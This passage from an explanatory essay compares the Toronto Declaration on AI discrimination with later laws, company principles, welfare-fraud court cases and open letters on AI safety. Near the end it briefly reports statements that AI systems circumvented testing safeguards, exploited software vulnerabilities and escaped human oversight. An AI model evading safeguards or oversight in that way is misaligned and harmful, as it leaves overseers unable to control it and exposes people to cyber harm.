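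Even once in force, the convention may do little about companies. Each party can either apply the treaty's principles to private actors or deal with those actors through other measures. Norway has declared that it will apply the principles, while Ukraine chose other measures. The EU will apply the principles through the AI Act and other relevant EU law, so the treaty's effect on companies in the EU largely depends on an Act whose main duties are on hold.

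Access Now's *Why human rights must be at the core of AI governance* (2024) complained that the AI Act and the convention are "so full of exceptions, exemptions, and derogations" that they make a mockery of their promises. Its examples include the Act's exemption of police and migration authorities from transparency requirements, and the convention's broad exemptions for national security and defence. The criticism is fair by the standard of the Declaration, which covers policing and has no such exemptions. "Mockery" goes too far for the AI Act, because welfare agencies, lenders and employers are not exempt, and most people are more likely to encounter a scoring system through one of these than at a border. The article also recalled the Declaration as an early call for enforceable rules, but did not claim that either law came from it.

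Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect earlier, in April 2019, less than a year after the Declaration's launch. Federal departments must complete an algorithmic impact assessment and publish the result before they use an automated system in administrative decisions. The assessment puts each system in one of four levels, with stricter requirements for outside review and human involvement at higher levels. Achiume praised Canada's reforms as "an important first step". The reforms cover only the federal government's own decisions, not private companies' systems.

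None of the three texts (the Act, the convention and the directive) mentions the Declaration. The link seems perhaps strongest for Canada's directive, because the Declaration was drafted in Toronto, a Canadian foreign ministry official took part, and the directive followed within a year. But a different part of the government, the Treasury Board, issued the directive, and the Declaration's organisers had borrowed the idea of an algorithmic impact assessment. The organisers, two large campaign groups, may still have had some influence through years of lobbying in Brussels and Strasbourg, but they would probably have had it without the Declaration.

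### The United States goes the other way

American lawyers call the effect test "disparate impact". On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing such liability. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money.

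An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so under Title VII a worker can still sue an employer whose hiring software screens out Black applicants without a good business reason. But the worker can expect much less federal help. The United States has also ratified the Covenant, so its obligations under international law haven't changed, though American courts generally don't let people sue under it directly. The United States signed the Council of Europe's convention in 2024, under the previous administration, but has not ratified it.

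This is the clearest conflict between a government's policy and the Declaration. A rule that covers only intentional discrimination would not apply to most of the earlier examples, including the welfare agency's model.

### Companies

At the launch, Microsoft's deputy general counsel, Steve Crown, called the Declaration a "hugely important step". In the same interview, he told ITBusiness.ca that "we don't want to see pre-emptive regulation" before people understand how to use existing legal tools. The two remarks would be easier to reconcile if the Declaration were only a guide to existing law, but paragraphs 24 and 40 call for binding rules on private companies. His caution may help explain why Microsoft never appeared on the endorsement list.

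Microsoft has continued to work with human rights bodies. In October 2026 it signed a cooperation agreement on AI with the Council of Europe in Strasbourg (Daws, 2026, *Council of Europe and Microsoft sign AI cooperation agreement*). The Council of Europe (2026) described the agreement's purpose as promoting human rights. Such an agreement is evidence of goodwill, but it does not show that Microsoft lets independent auditors examine its riskier systems, which paragraph 47(c) of the Declaration calls for.

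Google published its AI principles on 7 June 2018, three weeks after the Declaration. It promised to avoid unfair bias and listed applications it would not pursue, including technologies whose purpose goes against widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Google was probably responding less to the Declaration than to its employees, who had been protesting for months about its work on drone imagery for the Pentagon. In February 2025 it removed the list of excluded applications, which had also covered weapons. The revised principles still mention bias and human rights, but as aims that oversight and due diligence should serve. That brings the wording closer to the Declaration in one respect, since due diligence is the Declaration's own method. Under paragraph 48, however, companies should also keep a system off the market when the risk is too high, and without the list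 outsiders have less to hold Google to.

Many of the largest AI developers have committed to the UN Guiding Principles, according to Access Now's 2024 article. This is a general promise to do due diligence, and the Guiding Principles predate the Declaration by seven years, so it can't count as uptake of the Declaration. Achiume warned that companies may cite human rights "liberally for the public relations benefits" without changing how they work. Readers can check whether a company has changed by looking for published assessments that describe particular systems, the risks found and the changes made.

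The Wikimedia Foundation, one of the first endorsers, published something of this kind in 2025, a human rights impact assessment of AI and machine learning by an outside group, Taraaz. The researchers looked at the foundation's own tools, at generative AI made by others, and at the use of Wikipedia's content to train models. They described harms that might occur, not harms they had observed. That is a reasonable way to do the early part of due diligence, and publishing the assessment is in the spirit of paragraph 51. But the foundation had also committed to the Guiding Principles in 2021, so it might well have done the same without endorsing the Declaration. As a non-profit that doesn't sell risk scores, it also had less to lose than a commercial supplier.

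### Two welfare systems

Achiume described today's digital welfare states as "discriminatory", but the best-known judgment on one of them relied on the right to private life. The Dutch government's SyRI system combined personal data from many public bodies to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Civil liberties groups and a trade union sued, and on 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague decided that the legislation behind SyRI violated that right, which is protected by Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

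The court accepted that fighting fraud is a legitimate aim. But the government would not disclose the risk model or its indicators, and the court found the system too opaque for anyone to check whether the intrusion was justified. It also saw a risk that SyRI would link people to fraud because of poverty or a migrant background, since the authorities had used it in poorer districts. The court did not have to decide whether SyRI had actually discriminated. This helped the claimants, who could not have proved discrimination without the figures the government was withholding.

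The court declared that the legislation had no binding effect. This ended SyRI but did not compensate people the system had flagged, and the Declaration calls for both kinds of remedy. The judgment also shows that a court can enforce something close to paragraph 32(c)'s rule against black boxes, for which the Declaration could cite only a research institute. However, the court based its ruling on the right to privacy, and the ruling covered only a system that handled a great deal of personal data.

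In Denmark, Amnesty's November 2024 report *Coded Injustice* examined the fraud controls of Udbetaling Danmark, the authority that pays out most Danish benefits. The authority used up to 60 models, one of which took account of people's ties to countries outside the European Economic Area. Amnesty argued that such ties can stand in for ethnicity and migration status, and that the system threatened the rights to equality, privacy and social security. It relied mainly on documents and interviews instead of a statistical audit, so its evidence is good on what went into the models but much weaker on how often they wrongly flagged people from each group. Amnesty, which unlike the court in The Hague could only make recommendations, called for a binding ban on using data about foreign ties in fraud scoring.

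## How it compares with open letters about AI safety

The Toronto Declaration shares a source with the best-known open letters about AI safety. Its second note lists the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) among earlier work on the discriminatory risks of machine learning. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, held a conference in California in January 2017 where participants drew up the 23 principles. The note overstates their relevance, since none of them mentions discrimination or bias. The closest is probably principle 8, under which a system involved in a court's decision should give an explanation that a competent authority can audit. Under principle 11, AI should be compatible with "ideals of human dignity, rights, freedoms, and cultural diversity", which is a much weaker standard than a legal obligation. The last five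 principles concern the long term, and the institute quoted one of them in 2023 when it called for a pause in AI development.

### Four letters on advanced AI

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signers feared losing control of civilisation, as well as propaganda and job losses. They wanted labs and outside experts to write shared safety protocols during the pause, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not pause quickly.

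The *Statement on AI Risk*, which the non-profit Center for AI Safety released on 30 May 2023, is 22 words long. It calls for treating the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but doesn't specify who should do what. The center kept it short to make it easier for experts to voice such fears and to show how many others shared them.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a short text from October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing AI that far outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers can build such AI safely.

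In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of the companies building the most advanced AI models warned that AI may soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone can understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing that research. Two months later, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

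| Text | Harm feared | Addressed to | Basis of the demand | Action asked | Signers | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto Declaration (2018) | Discrimination | States and companies | Human rights law, UN Guiding Principles | 35 paragraphs of duties and remedies | 33 endorsers by April 2024, mostly civil society groups | A UN expert cited it; similar laws, but no documented link |
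| Asilomar AI Principles (2017) | Misuse, arms races, catastrophe | Mainly researchers and developers | Shared values | 23 general principles | 5,720 people | California's legislature endorsed them in 2018 |
| Pause letter (March 2023) | Loss of control, propaganda, lost jobs | AI labs, then governments | Research on risk, Asilomar Principles | Six-month pause | 31,810 people | No leading lab paused |
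| Extinction statement (May 2023) | Human extinction | Nobody in particular | Experts' standing | Treat the risk as a global priority | Hundreds of scientists and public figures, including heads of labs | First AI safety summit, November 2023 |
| Superintelligence statement (October 2025) | Extinction, lost jobs, liberties and control | Nobody in particular | Expert concern and public opinion | Prohibition until two conditions are met | More than 134,000 people | No prohibition |
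| Pacing the Frontier (July 2026) | AI progress outrunning control | US government | Employees' knowledge of the field | Support for pacing tools | 1,171 company employees | Leaders of 21 countries called for mandatory testing |

The last column lists events in order of time. It does not credit the letters with causing them.

The numbers of signers are not comparable either. Amnesty, with its millions of supporters, is one entry on the Declaration's list, while each member of the public who signs the superintelligence statement is counted separately. An early total of 71,390 for that statement included 5,000 people who had signed the same petition through the campaign group Ekō.

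### What it costs to sign

Because the Declaration lists duties, outsiders can check whether some of them are met. For example, they can check whether a welfare agency has told the public about its fraud model, a duty listed in paragraph 32(a). They can't check in the same way whether a government treats extinction as a global priority. But a long text gives a company's lawyers more to object to, and one unacceptable paragraph is enough to stop the company from signing.

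Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed the extinction statement, though none had signed the pause letter two months before. The statement did not commit their companies to anything, so they could sign it and keep training larger models. Even so, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that Meta's leaders had not signed.

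The pause letter had a deadline, which made its failure easy to see. Google announced in May 2023 that it was training a new model, Gemini, and in December it presented a version that beat GPT-4 on most of the tests it reported. Elon Musk, one of the letter's best-known signers, had announced his own AI company in July. The letter did not define "more powerful than GPT-4", and outsiders could not inspect training runs, but this mattered little because the signers had asked for a public pause and no leading lab announced one.

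It would be harder to tell when the conditions in the superintelligence statement had been met, because the signers did not specify how broad a consensus must be or who would measure public support. The definition of superintelligence also varies. The launch announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), covers AI that beats all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, a lower bar than the statement's "essentially all". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, described the proposal as a requirement for adequate safety measures and "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", though other signers may well have thought they were asking for a ban.

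The Future of Life Institute's newsletter listed researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta among the signers, but no head of any of those companies. So the heads of the leading labs signed the text that asked for nothing specific, but not the two that would have stopped some of their work. Three letters are a small sample, but Amnesty's experience with the Declaration is consistent with this pattern.

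*Pacing the Frontier* fits this pattern better than it first appears to. Although Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed it, it asks a government to help build the means of slowing down and doesn't ask the signers' employers to slow down. Euronews overstated the request in its headline, *The people building AI now want governments to slow down* (2026). The signers say competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone. That is a reasonable argument for coordination, but it is also convenient for a company that would prefer not to slow down first. Amodei went further in September and called on AI firms to slow down, according to Daily Sabah's *AI leaders call to slow development amid fears for humanity's future* (2026).

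### The Paris Call

Governments and companies signed a common text, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, in November 2026. President Macron of France hosted the meeting on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. A day later, the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) had added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and no longer included the company Sakana AI. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

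The developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build mechanisms for shutting models down, even during training. They also agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The Call sets no deadlines or common limit on risk, and it doesn't specify when a company must shut a model down. Paragraph 48 of the Declaration is stricter because it rules out deployment when the risk is too high.

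The signatories also promised "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise. This could become the Call's most demanding commitment, but it requires very little in a country whose authorities have set no standards.

The Call mentions neither discrimination nor human rights. Its passage on legal responsibility concerns "large-scale damages", which would not obviously cover a few hundred welfare claimants whom a model wrongly flagged. Most of the governments that signed have other laws on discrimination, so the omission doesn't necessarily mean they have lost interest in it. Still, it would be hard to use the Call to help those claimants.

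Microsoft praised the Declaration in 2018 but never endorsed it. It did sign the Call, probably in part because the Call asks for less. Companies also took part in the meeting that produced the Call, which offers them "legal certainty" in return. The Declaration offers companies no such benefit.

The Call names several earlier initiatives as groundwork, all by governments or international bodies except for some commitments that companies made at a summit in Seoul. It names none of the four letters, so by the standard applied to the Declaration, their influence on the Call is also undocumented. However, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who signed the extinction and superintelligence statements, runs LawZero, one of the civil society groups that supported the Call.

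### The dispute over attention

Supporters of the Declaration have long worried that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from people AI already harms. In 2018 Sherif Elsayed-Ali of Amnesty wrote, in openDemocracy's *Human rights and artificial intelligence*, that "dystopian or utopian visions" would distract from both the real risks and the benefits, so his complaint was about exaggeration in general.

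The dispute sharpened with the pause letter. Its first note cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models, as evidence of profound risks. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their two listed co-authors published a reply within days. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking synthetic media, but thought fearmongering overshadowed those proposals. They argued that the harms come from what companies are doing now, including exploiting workers and taking data, and that regulators should focus on transparency and accountability.

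Access Now went furthest. In 2024, it criticised AI safety groups tied to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, for focusing public attention on "speculative risks", and dismissed "science fiction risks that will never materialize".

Safety campaigners reply that governments can deal with both present harms and risks from later systems. In its 2023 press release, the Center for AI Safety called it "crucial" to address harms people already feel, and also argued for foresight about later systems. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) lists "systematic human rights violations" alongside loss of control among the crises governments should prevent. Mary Robinson, a former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights who signed the superintelligence statement, argued that AI could advance human rights but that the pursuit of superintelligence threatens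 "the very foundations of our common humanity".

Events have also weakened the charge of science fiction. In September 2026, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a statement by government leaders, observed that AI systems had recently been circumventing testing safeguards and exploiting vulnerabilities. In a letter to the US Senate that month, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and its allies cited models that had escaped human oversight and even committed cybersecurity crimes. Dawn Song, a security researcher at Meta, commented on *Pacing the Frontier* that AI agents can now find and exploit weaknesses in real software. None of this proves that AI will cause extinction, but it does show that developers cannot always contain their systems, a possibility Access Now ruled out with the word "never".

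Part of the disagreement is about values, which no incident can settle. Under Asilomar principle 21, the effort spent on a risk should be proportional to its "expected impact", meaning its size multiplied by its probability. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people has an expected toll of 80 million deaths, which would outweigh almost any case of discrimination. Access Now objects to this kind of reasoning as "radically utilitarian". Under human rights law, a welfare agency owes innocent claimants equal treatment regardless of the result of that calculation.

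Human rights law can also apply to catastrophic risks. The UN Human Rights Committee's General Comment No. 36 extends states' duty to protect life to reasonably foreseeable threats. If loss of control over AI is such a threat, a state has to act on it as well as on discrimination, and the two duties conflict only over money and time.

### Testing the distraction claim

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of catastrophe make the public care less about present harms. They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or stressed its benefits, and then rated their concern about various risks.

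People who read the headlines about catastrophe became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias. Overall, participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that worrying about catastrophe makes people worry less about immediate harms. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of news coverage, since participants read only a few headlines and answered straight away.

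Campaigners also need hearing time and funding more than they need public concern. A survey respondent can give every risk the highest rating, but a parliamentary committee with ten days for hearings on AI must divide them between topics such as extinction and hiring software, and a foundation can spend each grant only once. To test this version of the claim, researchers would have to track hearings, staff and grants over several years.

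The evidence is limited and points both ways. The EU's delay to its high-risk rules and the American retreat from disparate-impact liability are serious setbacks for the Declaration's aims, and both can be explained without the influence of safety campaigners. But the letter from ARI and its allies shows how present harms can lose priority. Consumer Reports, Common Cause and Public Citizen signed it alongside safety groups. It calls binding standards for advanced AI the "necessary foundation", covers child safety on chatbots in one sentence near the end, and does not mention discrimination.

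People also sign these letters for different reasons. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, then students at MIT, contacted the first hundred signers of the pause letter. Relatively few of those who replied expected AI to threaten humanity soon. Many worried more about how fast companies were competing, and many doubted a pause would happen. These early signers are not a representative sample of all 31,810, but their answers are a good reason not to count every signature as a prediction of extinction.

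Campaigners from the two sides now sometimes work together. American trade unions and civic groups support *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), as do the Future of Life Institute and Pause AI. The logos at the top of its website do not include those of Amnesty or Access Now.

Researchers are more divided. *Mind the Gap!* (2025), by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers on AI safety and AI ethics from twelve machine learning and language-processing conferences. More than 80% of collaborations stayed within one field, and about 5% of the papers accounted for over 85% of the links between the two. This doesn't prove hostility, since specialists in most subjects write mainly with each other, but it does mean that contact between the fields depends on rather few people. Laura Weidinger of Google may be one of them. She led a 2021 paper on the ethical and social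 risks of language models that the pause letter cited, and she signed *Pacing the Frontier* in 2026.
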